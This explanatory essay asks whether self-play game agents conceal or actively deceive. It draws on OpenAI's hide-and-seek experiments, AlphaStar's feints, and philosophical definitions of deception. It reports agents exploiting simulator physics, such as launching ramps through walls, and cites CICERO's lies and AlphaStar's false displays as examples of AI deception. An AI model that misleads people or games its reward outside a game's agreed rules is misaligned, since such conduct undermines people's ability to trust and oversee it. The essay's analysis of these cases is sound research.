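# Concealment and active deception in agents trained by self-play

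## What are self-play agents, and how can they hide or mislead?

In self-play, a game-playing program trains by competing against copies of itself and learning from the results. This method has produced programs stronger than any human at Go, chess, poker and Stratego. In games where players cannot see everything, these programs also learn to hide information from their opponents and, by some accounts, to mislead them.

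Hiding and misleading can take different forms. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek that the AI company OpenAI built in 2019, the hiders use their head start to push boxes across the doorways of a room and lock them in place, so the seekers find the way blocked once they are free to move. In the strategy game StarCraft II, an army appears outside one of a player's bases, and while the player rushes troops over to defend it, the real attack hits a different base.

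Concealment and active deception both depend on an opponent who cannot see the whole field. From the outside, the seekers seem only to lack a fact, while the defending player seems to believe something false and loses a base as a result. To say whether a trained program really conceals or deceives, we need to know how such programs learn and what it could mean for one to believe anything.

### How an agent learns by playing itself

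Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. At each time step the program, which researchers call an agent, receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number, the reward. The rule that turns what the agent observes and remembers into actions is its policy. In every case here the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers inside it. Training nudges those numbers so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more likely, and actions which led to less become rarer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal as maximising

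E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

the expected sum of the rewards r at every time step t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula contains nothing about how to get the reward.

The rewards can be very simple. In OpenAI's game, the hiders score +1 when all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers score the opposite. There is also a penalty for running too far out of the play area. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used an even simpler reward. Generals.io is a browser game in which players grow armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, the "general". The agent got +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and nothing before the end of the game, which lasted about 730 turns on average. If the agent makes a diversion on turn 300, it gets no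 reward for the diversion itself, so the habit can only grow because such diversions tended to come before wins.

In self-play, some version of the learner's own policy controls its opponents, so the learner always faces opponents of about its own strength. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of the search methods behind programs like AlphaGo, found that many papers use the term to mean different things, probably because it has no accepted definition. Straka and his co-authors used only the newest version of the policy as the opponent. *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced DeepMind's StarCraft II player, describes a league in which frozen earlier competitors stay on as opponents so that newer ones don't forget how to beat them. In the hide-and-seek experiments in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a single network played both the hiders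 and the seekers.

A program can hide information from its own copy, and even fool it, because the two share a policy but receive different observations. In poker, for example, two copies of the same program hold different cards, and neither can see the other's.

### What an agent cannot see, and what it believes

Go is a game of perfect information because both players see every stone. Poker is partially observable, which means that players cannot see everything that matters, in this case each other's cards. In StarCraft, the "fog of war" hides what the other side is building, so a player has to send out scouts to discover it. Generals.io also has fog, and a player sees only the squares it owns, the squares touching them, and a public scoreboard with everyone's total land and army. Even without the fog, neither side would know what the other is about to do, because both move at the same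 time. In hide-and-seek, an agent gets information about another player or a box only if it is in the agent's line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of the agent.

An agent in this position needs a memory, because a tank it saw ten seconds ago is probably still around. One common solution is a recurrent network, which combines each new observation with a list of numbers carried over from the previous step (its "hidden state") and passes the updated list to the next step. AlphaStar and the hide-and-seek agents have this type of memory. The Generals.io agent instead receives some remembered facts as part of its input, such as the enemy general's location once the agent has spotted it.

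What would an ideal player do with such a memory? It would keep a probability for each thing that might be out there, and revise the probabilities as evidence came in. Suppose the enemy army is at either the north base or the south base. The agent has no idea which, so it gives each a probability of one half. Then its scout glimpses a few soldiers on the north road. Say that a scout sees this 80% of the time when the army is in the north, and 20% of the time when the army is in the south, since there are always some stragglers. By Bayes' rule the probability of north is now

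(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

An empty road would have been evidence as well. It would have taken north down to 0.2.

This has the same form as the Tiger problem, a standard exercise that *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) uses as its running example. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with treasure, and can listen for noises before opening either. The sensible policy is to listen until it is fairly sure which door is safe. Unlike the tiger, which does not choose its noises strategically, an enemy commander can influence what the scout sees on the road. All hiding and misleading in these games comes from that influence.

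Researchers call this probability over what the agent cannot see a "belief". Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether trained networks have anything like beliefs, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into them. They used small mazes and a hill-walking task, where they could compute the correct belief exactly or approximate it. As their recurrent networks learned the tasks, the hidden states carried more and more information about the correct belief, and the designs that carried more of it tended to score higher. Information that was irrelevant to the task faded away. The networks came to track the relevant probabilities because this helped them get reward.

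The evidence is thinner for a full-sized game. Straka and his colleagues looked inside their Generals.io agent and found most of it unreadable, except for one attention head, a component that gives weight to different patches of the board. At the start of one game, its weight lay in a broad band around the agent's own base, which fits the rule that the two generals never start close together. The band narrowed to about a third of the map after first contact with the enemy, then narrowed again without any new sighting, perhaps because an enemy at one of the nearer spots would have attacked by then. Over 2,048 games, in the period after contact but before the agent had seen the enemy general, the head's highest weight was on the general's patch 32% of the time and within one patch of it 79% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 12% for random guessing. These results are very hard to explain unless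 the network holds some estimate of where the general is, but they don't prove that the agent acts on that estimate, as Straka and colleagues acknowledge.

A more direct way to measure an agent's beliefs is to train a second network to predict what the agent cannot see. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, did this for Ataraxos, their program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their pieces from each other. They trained the second network only to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, using finished self-play games in which every piece's identity was on record. Its predictions can be read as the program's belief at any moment. AlphaStar and the hide-and-seek agents came with no such network, so their beliefs have to be inferred from how they play or from the internals of their networks. Whether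 any of this is belief in the full human sense is disputed. Here, "belief" means the probability that an agent's internal state or behaviour implies for a fact the agent cannot see.

### Tactics that nobody wrote

Researchers call a tactic emergent when it appears during training without being specified in the reward. Fort-building in hide-and-seek is a clear example. Baker and colleagues gave the agents no direct incentive to touch the boxes, and the hiders just ran away until they began to build shelters after about 25 million games. OpenAI wrote that its researchers "did not know our environment supported" some of the later strategies.

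Designers still influence emergent tactics through the way they set up training. At the normal starting distance of 17 steps or more, a beginner in Generals.io almost never finds the enemy general by chance, so Straka and his co-authors started training with the two generals only two to six steps apart and widened the gap in stages. DeepMind gave the agents in its league individual objectives in addition to winning, such as beating one particular rival or building more of a certain unit. None of these arrangements specifies a hiding place or a feint, but they affect which tactics the agents get a chance to find.

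A behavior that nobody designed into an agent may still have been learned from people. The Generals.io agent, Ataraxos and the hide-and-seek agents all started from random play, but AlphaStar learned to imitate human players from a large collection of recorded matches before it played any league games. This alone made it good enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. Human StarCraft players often use diversions, so if AlphaStar uses them too, it may have copied them from people and kept them because they won games, rather than inventing them.

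### Three things an agent can do to an opponent

In the example of the two bases, the roles are now reversed. The agent commands the army, and the opponent's scout is looking for it.

The agent could destroy the only bridge, so that the opponent can't cross the river even if it knows where everyone is. This is an example of denying means, which is taking away the opponent's tools or options regardless of what it knows or believes.

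The agent could keep its army behind hills that no scout visits. The opponent started by assigning a probability of one half to each base, and those probabilities don't change. This is concealment, which keeps a truth from a target without giving it evidence for a falsehood.

The agent could instead keep its army in the south and send a handful of soldiers up the north road in plain view. The opponent's scout sees them, and the opponent, calculating correctly, assigns a probability of 0.8 to the wrong base. This is active deception, which means giving a target evidence for something false so that it starts or continues to believe it. If the opponent then marches north while the real attack comes from the south, the handful of soldiers was a feint. The equivalent in a card game is a bluff, which is play that suggests a hidden card is stronger or weaker than it is.

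These are working labels, and some cases don't fit them neatly. Shooting the scout takes away one of the opponent's tools and also hides the army. A wall of boxes blocks a seeker's movement as well as its view. The empty road is harder to classify. Suppose the army is in the north but stays off the road. The scout reports that the road is empty, and the opponent, reasoning correctly, now assigns a probability of 0.8 to the army being in the south. The agent only hid and showed the opponent nothing false, yet the opponent is as wrong as it would have been after a feint.

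Separate labels for hiding and misleading are still useful, because much of the writing on AI deception doesn't distinguish between the two, and it often uses game-playing agents as examples. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their first case is the lies of CICERO, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, and their second is AlphaStar's feints. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the same two examples. Other writers define deception more broadly. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with language models playing the party game Among Us, the term includes falsifying a claim, hiding information, and speaking in a way that invites a wrong belief. By that definition, the hiders behind their boxes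 could count as deceivers just for being out of sight.

Like Park and his co-authors, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) start from false beliefs in *AI Deception* (a different survey with the same main title), but they also count omissions such as "strategic silence" as deceptive signals. They write that AlphaStar showed false troop positions while concealing its real offensive. These two claims need different evidence. A recording of the match is enough to establish that the attacking army was out of the opponent's sight, but establishing the claim about false positions would require knowing how the opponent interpreted the troops it could see.

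## Where do philosophers draw the line between concealing and deceiving?

Philosophers who write about deception mostly have conversations in mind, but their definitions don't depend on talk, so they apply fairly well to armies on a map. In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), James Edwin Mahon reviews the main definitions and the problem cases that led people to change them.

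### What it takes to deceive someone

The dictionary definition of deceiving, causing someone to believe what is false, is too broad. A red lamp can make someone believe that a white cup is red, but the lamp isn't a deceiver in the way that a con artist is. People also cause false beliefs by accident. Suppose Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk about C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him, because they think deceiving has to be intentional. But Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allowed for unintentional deception in an often-cited 1977 paper, and *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) defines deception by the function of a behavior instead of the intention behind it.

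Deceiving also requires that the target end up with a false belief, whereas a lie is still a lie even if nobody believes it. So if troops march up the north road and the opponent takes no notice, the march was at most an attempt to deceive.

A person can deceive without speaking. In Immanuel Kant's example, a man who wants to catch a thief packs his bag as though he were leaving on holiday. The thief sees the bag and concludes that the man is going away. Cohen (2017) points out in *Manipulation and Deception* that packing a suitcase in plain view works almost like a sentence, since everybody knows what it normally means. The deceiver doesn't have to show or say anything untrue either. In an old joke, Pavel tells the distrustful Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, which is true, hoping that Trofim will take it for a lie and conclude that he is going to Minsk. The deceiver may also never address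 the target. Two criminals who know that the FBI is listening to their call can fool the agents by discussing a pick-up that isn't going to happen.

These points apply to games. In the earlier example, the soldiers on the north road are real, and nobody is addressing the scout who sees them. Seeing them can still lead the scout to a false conclusion, just as seeing Kant's packed bag leads people to think he is going on a trip.

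A person who already believes something false can still be deceived about it. In *Lying and Deception* (2010), Thomas Carson counts it as deception when someone intentionally causes another person to believe a falsehood or to persist in believing it. Chisholm and Feehan's test for the second case is whether the person would have given up the belief without the deceiver's act. If the opponent already thinks that the army is in the north but is beginning to doubt it, a few extra campfires on the northern hills will deceive just as well as the original soldiers did.

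Carson also considered a looser version, in which the deceiver needn't think the belief is false, as long as he doesn't think it's true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but persuades Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her under this version. This matters in practice when the suspected deceiver is a neural network, because an observer would only have to show that the network did not represent the falsehood as true, rather than that it represented the truth somewhere.

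The last condition concerns how the false belief is caused. Suppose Andrew intentionally makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by operating on Ben's brain. Andrew has caused a false belief on purpose, but "deceived" seems the wrong word. The word fits if Andrew instead writes a book that purports to prove that English vampires exist, and Ben reads it and believes it. In *A Definition of Deceiving* (2007), Mahon concluded that deception has to involve the agency of the person deceived. In Mahon's full definition, a deceiver intentionally gives another person a false belief, or keeps one going, while knowing or rightly thinking that it is false, and does so by bringing about evidence for the other person to base it on.

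Carson was willing to allow a definition without the evidence condition, and Mahon, reviewing Carson's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, came to think that secret brain surgery should at least be a candidate for deception. The condition also has a result that is hard to accept. On Mahon's view, Andrew has not deceived Ben if he merely gets Ben to read a vampire book that somebody else wrote. But a commander who finds old tank tracks leading north and lures an enemy scout to look at them is surely tricking the scout, whoever made the tracks. It would be better to count steering someone toward misleading evidence as one way of bringing that evidence about.

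In a game like StarCraft, the evidence condition is easy to meet, because a player can change an opponent's beliefs only by changing what the opponent observes, not by operating on its brain or rewriting its network.

Cohen would narrow the definition further. A drug company makes its tranquilizers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers wrongly conclude that the pills are stronger than a rival's identical orange ones. The company intended this, but Cohen denies that it deceived anyone, because a color isn't a claim and so can't be false. In his view, deception requires a stated or implied falsehood that directly causes the false belief. *Deceiving versus manipulating* (Fallis, 2024) responds with a definition based on evidence instead. A feint probably counts as deception under either definition. Troops marching toward a base are evidence of an attack there, and their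 march is about as close to a claim that one is coming as anything in a war can be.

### Is hiding a kind of deceiving?

Every definition so far requires a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan thought this covered only half of the subject. They called that half positive deception, in which the target gains or keeps a false belief, and added negative deception, in which the target loses a true belief or never gets one. Each of these four outcomes can happen by commission, when the deceiver acts to cause it, or by omission, when the deceiver lets it happen, which makes eight cases.

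| What happens to the target | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires a false belief (positive) | You pack a bag so that a thief thinks you are leaving | You let a colleague believe a news story that the boss resigned for health reasons, though you know better |
| Keeps a false belief (positive) | You light extra campfires when the enemy begins to doubt | You don't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus |
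| Loses a true belief (negative) | You distract a forgetful person so that a memory goes for good | You see the distraction coming and don't prevent it |
| Never acquires a true belief (negative) | You hide the newspaper so that someone doesn't learn of an earthquake abroad | You know about the earthquake and don't mention it |

The hidden newspaper is a case of concealment, and the main dispute is whether it belongs in the table. Chisholm and Feehan were a little uneasy about including it. Mahon recounts in *Secrets vs. Lies* that they labelled this cell deception *secundum quid* (in a qualified sense) and noted that Augustine and Thomas Aquinas had approved of hiding the truth without calling it deception.

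Mahon objects that ignorance isn't error. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from someone who is sure that it is Riga (it is Tallinn). The person without the newspaper has never considered whether there was an earthquake, so she has no false belief about it. It would be odd to say that the company in the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* deceives its clients by erasing their memories of their former lovers.

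Don Fallis gives the best reply to Mahon, and he accepts Mahon's use of the word "deceiving." *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* (2017) treats deceiving as one of several ways of making people ignorant. James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, lied to Congress when he said that the National Security Agency did not collect data on millions of Americans. He did so to keep the public from knowing how far the surveillance went. Anyone who believed him was both mistaken and ignorant, since being mistaken about something includes being ignorant of the truth about it. Fallis argues that leaving a person ignorant is just as much a way of manipulating what she does as deceiving her is.

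Fallis is right that concealing and deceiving can have the same effect, but they can still be different acts. A seeker who has no idea where the hider is may lose just as badly as one who is searching the wrong room. Similarly, a locked door and a wrong address both keep a visitor out of the house, but someone investigating afterward would look for different things in each case. The wrong address works only if the visitor saw or heard something and formed a belief from it.

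Carson used more detailed terms for the cases in between. Withholding information is just not offering it, while concealing it means doing something to stop the other person from finding out. Keeping someone in the dark includes all active concealment and some withholding. By Carson's definition, if I know something you don't, I keep you in the dark about it when I actively and intentionally prevent you from learning it. I also do so if I fail to tell you when I know that you want the information and I could easily give it, or when I have a role in which people expect me to provide it. Carson isn't keeping his neighbor in the dark about having once been a Cub Scout, even though she doesn't know it. Fallis, in *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, objects to definitions built on concealing and withholding, because Fallis focuses on the state the person ends up in, however she got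 there.

On Carson's account, withholding information is not deception in itself, but it can become deception when there is a clear expectation that the information will be provided. A tax adviser who knows of a large exemption and doesn't mention it causes the client to believe there is no way to save more. In his review, Mahon accepts that the client may end up with this false belief but doubts that the adviser has necessarily deceived the client. The adviser might be lazy, or might be hoping not to be asked, and a broken duty to speak doesn't prove an intention to deceive.

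### Two broader views

Outside philosophy, people often group hiding and falsifying together. The psychologist Paul Ekman counts both as lying. In the Paul Ekman Group's *Deception*, a man who lost his job that day lies by concealment if he shrugs when his partner asks how work was, and by falsification if he says he got a promotion.

Ekman's definition seems to count against Mahon, except in games, where one of its conditions changes the result. Ekman defines a lie as a deliberate choice to mislead someone "without giving prior notification of that intention." In the Paul Ekman Group's *Concealment and Falsification*, Ekman gives the example of diplomats, who expect one another to conceal a great deal but not to say anything false. Players of hide-and-seek know from the game's name that others will hide, so a child behind the sofa isn't lying by this definition. Neither is a poker player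 who bluffs, since everyone at the table knows that the rules allow it. The definition therefore covers much less in games than in marriages. It also doesn't distinguish the child's hiding from the poker player's bluff, which is the distinction needed here.

Barton Whaley, an expert on military deception, developed his 1982 theory with armies in mind. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project against disinformation, summarizes the theory as six tricks that either hide something real or show something false. Masking, for instance, hides a real thing by making it invisible. *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a National Academies report on human performance, calls hiding the real "dissimulation" and showing the false "simulation". Whaley held that every deception does both, because whoever hides one thing shows something else in its place.

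This claim is plausible in one direction. Showing something false usually requires hiding something true, because a feint in the north is useless if the enemy can see the real army marching south. The converse, that hiding something true always involves showing something false, would make it hard to keep concealment separate from deception. Every hidden army would come with a false display, even if the display was only an empty field. Whether an empty field can be a false display depends on who is looking at it.

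### When hiding produces a false belief

A woman buying a house believes that the roof is sound. An old surveyor's letter in the kitchen drawer would have shown her that it isn't, but the seller burns it. She doesn't know about the letter and has no reason to expect one, so its absence gives her no evidence about the roof. Carson's definition counts this as deception, because the seller intentionally causes her to persist in a false belief. Mahon's does not, because the seller only destroys evidence against the belief and produces none for it.

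There is a case for each verdict. The seller has behaved badly, and the buyer has a false belief about the roof, whereas the woman without the newspaper was only unaware of the earthquake. But burning the letter did not cause the buyer's false belief. By the definitions of concealment and active deception used so far, it is concealment, though it helps preserve her mistake.

The empty road is different because it gives the opponent a false belief it didn't have before. The opponent began at even odds and ended up fairly sure of the wrong base. It also has a reason for that belief, since an army in the north usually puts soldiers on that road and the commander kept them off it.

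Now change one thing. Let the opponent know that this commander always keeps the army off the roads. An empty road is then certain if the army is in the north, and still 80% likely if it is in the south, where the occasional straggler might wander up. The probability of north becomes

(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56.

The army is in the same place and the scout makes the same report, but this opponent's probability estimate has barely moved from one half, and the small shift is toward the truth. Hiding something can leave a target badly mistaken if it doesn't expect the hiding, but leaves it about as ignorant as before if it does. Signalling theorists have ways of measuring how large the mistake is.

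Carson's tax adviser fits the same pattern. Her silence misleads the client because advisers normally mention exemptions, so the client has reason to think there are none. Silence from a stranger on a train would give no such reason. Ekman's diplomats learn little from their counterparts' silence because they know their counterparts keep quiet about most things. These writers were arguing about duties and honesty rather than probabilities, but in their cases, as in the arithmetic, what a listener can infer from silence depends on what the listener expects the speaker to disclose.

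Even when the opponent is naive, though, the commander isn't necessarily a deceiver, because Mahon's definition requires him to intend the false belief. He may have stayed off the road only to avoid being seen, without considering what the enemy would conclude, or he may have wanted the enemy to rush south. His army moves the same way in both cases, but only the second meets Mahon's definition.

### From the hiding place to the decoy

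Military examples run from plain hiding to plain fakery, and they are worth going through in that order.

A tank behind a hill is merely hidden if no scout comes that way, because the enemy receives no evidence about it. If a scout looks at the near side of the hill and reports that the area is clear, the enemy receives misleading evidence, as in the empty road example.

Camouflage is less simple, because the enemy may look straight at the tank. Green paint makes a tank in a wood hard to notice, which is Whaley's masking, and a scout who overlooks it believes roughly what he would have believed if the wood had been empty. If the same tank is disguised as a haystack, he forms a new false belief, that there is a haystack, based on evidence someone made for him to see. *Using Deception to Hide Things from Hackers*, a paper on computer security, describes three ways an adversary can discover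 something, any of which hiding can defeat: observing it directly, gathering evidence and forming hypotheses, or learning from others. In these terms, green paint defeats observation, while the haystack disguise also leads the scout to a false hypothesis.

In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether it is lawful to lay ambushes*, Aquinas held that a soldier in a just war may hide his purpose from the enemy and that ambushes cannot "be properly called deceptions". He allowed that a man may "be deceived" because we don't declare our purpose to him (text at Douay-Rheims Bible Online). He still didn't count ambushes as deceptions, because nobody can reasonably demand that others hide nothing from him. His argument concerns what soldiers owe one another and leaves open what the victims of an ambush believe.

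*On Lying, Concealment, and Strategic Deception*, the Lyceum Institute's invitation to a discussion evening in 2026, asks whether an ambush only withholds information or intentionally produces a false belief. It can do either. If soldiers enter a valley with no idea whether it is safe, the ambush only withholds information. If they already assumed the enemy was miles away, it leaves that false belief in place. But if they entered because their scout saw nobody, the hiding produced their false belief.

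The decoy is the easy case. Ten inflatable tanks in a field give the enemy evidence of ten tanks that don't exist. Even if ten real tanks stand next to them in full view, the enemy will count twenty. Whaley could reply that the display still hides the fact that half of the tanks are rubber. That is true, but counting it as "hiding the real" makes the term too broad to identify anything in particular.

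### Why the difference matters morally

Most people accept a duty not to deceive, but hardly anyone accepts a general duty to disclose. The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Mahon quotes, wrote that "every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not." Cohen's *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023) argues that a default duty to reveal our intentions would leave us with very little privacy, which would explain part of this difference. Mahon thinks the usual view is too lenient about secrets, since keeping relevant information from someone in a conversation also needs a justification, if a weaker one. Fallis would give ignorance and deception roughly the same moral weight. Games are different because their rules may permit both concealment and deception. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that one can't lie to a person who has expressly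 consented to hear untruths, and poker players come fairly close to giving that consent. So calling a move in a game deceptive is a factual claim about what it did to the other player, and doesn't yet imply that the move was wrong.

### Four questions for any case

Taken together, these definitions and the trouble they run into suggest four things to ask about a suspected deception.

1. **Is the target ignorant or mistaken?** An opponent that spreads its probabilities evenly over the map is ignorant. One that puts most of them on the wrong base is mistaken, and if it was already mistaken beforehand, we also need to know whether it would otherwise have found out.

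2. **Did the act add evidence or remove it?** Decoys add it and burnt letters remove it. An absence counts as added evidence when the target had reason to expect that it would see something.

3. **Does the act work through the target's belief?** A commander who finds the only bridge destroyed can't cross, whatever he believes. A feint stops working as soon as the opponent knows it is a feint. A hiding place also fails once the seeker knows about it, so an act can pass this test and still be no more than concealment.

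4. **Was the target's ignorance or error the aim, or a side effect?** An army may take the forest path to stay out of sight, or because it is shorter. With a human commander, we could read the orders or ask him afterward. A policy that came out of millions of games has no orders to read, and it may have nothing that deserves to be called an intention.

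## Do the hide-and-seek agents deceive the seekers or only hide from them?

There are no written orders to examine for the hiders in OpenAI's game, but Baker and colleagues described their tactics in enough detail to apply the four questions to each one. The hiders block the seekers' view and take away their tools. Baker and colleagues report no decoy or false trail in the main paper or its appendices. This doesn't fully rule out deception, because hiding alone can sometimes leave a seeker with a false belief, and the statistics the researchers kept would not have revealed a decoy.

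### The rules of the game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The field contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. A game lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 (40%) are a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and nobody scores. In the remaining 144, each team scores +1 or −1 at every step, depending on visibility. The penalty for going too far outside the play area, an 18-metre square, is −10.

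Agents can move, grab nearby objects, and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so the seekers cannot move a box that the hiders have locked.

Each agent receives the positions and velocities of the players and objects in its view as numbers, not images. It also has 30 range sensors spaced evenly around its body, similar to a lidar, and it receives the team of every player. A hider therefore can't disguise itself as a box or a seeker, because the seeker's observation either includes the hider with the correct label or omits it.

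When Baker and colleagues gave each agent its own network instead of a shared one, the agents went through the same stages but needed more games. The tactics therefore don't depend on sharing a network.

Baker and colleagues describe the seekers as "immobilized" while the hiders prepare, as does OpenAI in its own account, and neither account mentions a blindfold. If the normal rules of sight apply, a seeker facing the right way could watch the hiders build. It would then know exactly where they went, but it could also fall for a false trail, which a hider can lay only where a seeker might see it.

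### Six stages

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp up to the fort and jump in. After 10 million more, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area during preparation, lock them there, and build their fort a safe distance away.

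Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box and ride it to the fort. This "box surfing" is possible because an agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is gripping moves with it. "We were definitely surprised by things like that, like box surfing," Baker told Quanta Magazine. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

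The other surprises from the main game also come from the physics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior, recounts that the field originally had no boundaries, and hiders would grab a wall and run backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Later hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, which sent it through the outer wall and out of the game. Packt, a technology publisher, described seekers launching themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. No hider in these cases showed a seeker something that sent it to the wrong place.

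### Which tactics would work on a seeker that knew everything?

One way to sort the tactics is to ask whether each would work against a seeker that always knows where everyone and everything is. A tactic that works by misleading the seeker should fail.

| Tactic | When it appeared | Against a seeker that knew every position | What the tactic does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding behind a wall | Start of training | Fails once the seeker walks over | Conceals |
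| Carrying a box as a shield | Variant without walls, lone hiders | Works while the box stays in between | Blocks sight |
| Building a fort | About 25 million games | Works until the seeker can climb in | Blocks sight and movement |
| Locking ramps at the edge | About 110 million games | Works | Denies means |
| Locking all the boxes | After box surfing | Works | Denies means |
| Trapping the seekers in a corner | Food-protection variant | Works | Denies means |

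The last row comes from a variant in which sight doesn't affect the score. The seekers score by collecting food pellets in the middle of the field, and the hiders lose whatever the seekers gain. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a big fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in, which the researchers called "completely surprising". This tactic doesn't depend on deception, since the seekers could know everything that had happened and still be stuck.

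Ramp locking belongs in the same category, because a seeker that saw the hiders lock the ramps would be hardly better off than one that didn't.

The fort conceals little about where the hiders are, even though it looks like the most elaborate piece of hiding in the game. A closed ring of boxes is conspicuous and normally has hiders inside. From the third stage on, the seekers dragged a ramp to the fort and jumped in, which suggests they treated it as the hiders' likely location. They may have watched the hiders go in, or they may just have learned that climbing into closed forts leads to reward, but in either case they had the right location.

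Stronger evidence comes from a variant in which Baker and colleagues put food near the center of the field and gave the hiders extra points for eating it while every hider was out of sight. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food. Since the food was always in the central area, a seeker could have predicted roughly where the fort would be before the game began. The hiders still ate more as they got better at building stable forts, except for a plateau when the seekers discovered ramps.

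A fort can be this obvious and still succeed because seekers earn reward for seeing hiders, not for knowing where they are. The fort conceals the hiders' exact positions inside and what they are doing, but its main effect is to block the seekers' line of sight. Even under Chisholm and Feehan's broad use of "deception", which counts preventing a true belief as negative deception, a fort that reveals its occupants' location is a poor example.

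### What could a seeker be wrong about?

The seekers can be wrong about where things are, though not about which agents are hiders. If a seeker spends most of the game searching an empty room while the hiders sit next door, the hiders may seem to have misled it.

A seeker can lose without being deceived. Suppose a hider picks one of several rooms and the seeker may open only one. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), which had language models play a similar game, gives the hider's equilibrium strategy, which is to choose uniformly at random. With n rooms, the hider then wins (n − 1)/n of the time, or three games in four when there are four rooms. A seeker that understands this assigns each of the four rooms a probability of one quarter. When it opens one and finds nobody, it correctly raises the other three to one third each, so it loses without ever holding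 a false belief. Because it had to open some room, its choice of an empty one is very weak evidence that it expected to find the hider there.

A better case for deception is the reverse one, where the room looks empty and isn't. The seeker glances in from the doorway, and the hider is behind a box. Say the seeker expects hiders to be careless, so that it would see a hider in that room 90% of the time. After seeing nobody, it gives the room a probability of

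(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.75) ≈ 0.03.

It is now 97% sure that the hider is somewhere else, and it's wrong, just like the opponent who saw the empty road.

But if the seeker knows that hiders usually get behind boxes, and that a glance from the doorway finds them only 20% of the time, the calculation becomes

(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.75) ≈ 0.21.

That is close to the quarter it started with. The real seekers had played millions of games against hiders that use boxes, so the second calculation probably describes them better, although Baker and colleagues didn't measure it. If any hiders in this study deceived seekers, it was most likely the early ones, which hid behind walls and boxes before seekers had learned to check there. Even then, the false belief looks like a side effect, because the hider got its +1 for being out of sight, whatever the seeker concluded.

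The ramps raise a different problem. Suppose a seeker sees a ramp by the east wall, and the hiders drag it away while it is out of the seeker's view. When the seeker goes back for the ramp, it has a false belief about where the ramp is. But the belief was true when the seeker formed it, and the hiders did nothing to support it afterward. This is closest to the case of the seller who burned the surveyor's letter, except that the missing ramp hurts the seeker even if it finds out at once that the ramp is gone.

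### Do the agents keep track of things they can't see?

All of this assumes that a seeker has some memory of things that have gone out of view. Baker and colleagues tested for that with a task called object counting. They pinned an agent in place while six boxes moved left or right at random and disappeared behind walls. Long after the last box had disappeared, the agent had to report how many had gone each way. The researchers froze the trained network and trained a small new component to read the number from the network's memory state, so the test measured what the memory already contained.

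The hide-and-seek agents were slightly worse at counting than agents trained by count-based exploration, a method that rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. This is a bit disappointing for anyone who hoped that hide-and-seek would teach object permanence. Oddly, agents from the first stage, when the game was all running and chasing, counted much better than every baseline and every later stage. The ability faded as the agents learned to use tools.

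Baker and colleagues conjecture that the counting task depends on something not strongly related to navigation or tool use. Alternatively, the agents may have stopped needing the information. Lambrechts and colleagues found that recurrent networks drop information irrelevant to their task, and a box that the hiders have locked stays in place. This explanation is a guess, and Baker's study doesn't test it.

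The navigation results were better. In one task, the agent has to find a box in one of six rooms, lock it, and return to where it started. In another, it has to lock four boxes in an order it can discover only by trying, using ramps to get between rooms that have no doors. Hide-and-seek agents slightly outperformed both the count-based agents and agents trained from scratch on these tasks. On the first task, they also improved with every stage of hide-and-seek, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first stage. But these agents got further training on the tasks, so the scores reflect both what they remembered and how well they could learn. OpenAI wrote that hide-and-seek training did not drastically improve performance across the whole set of tests.

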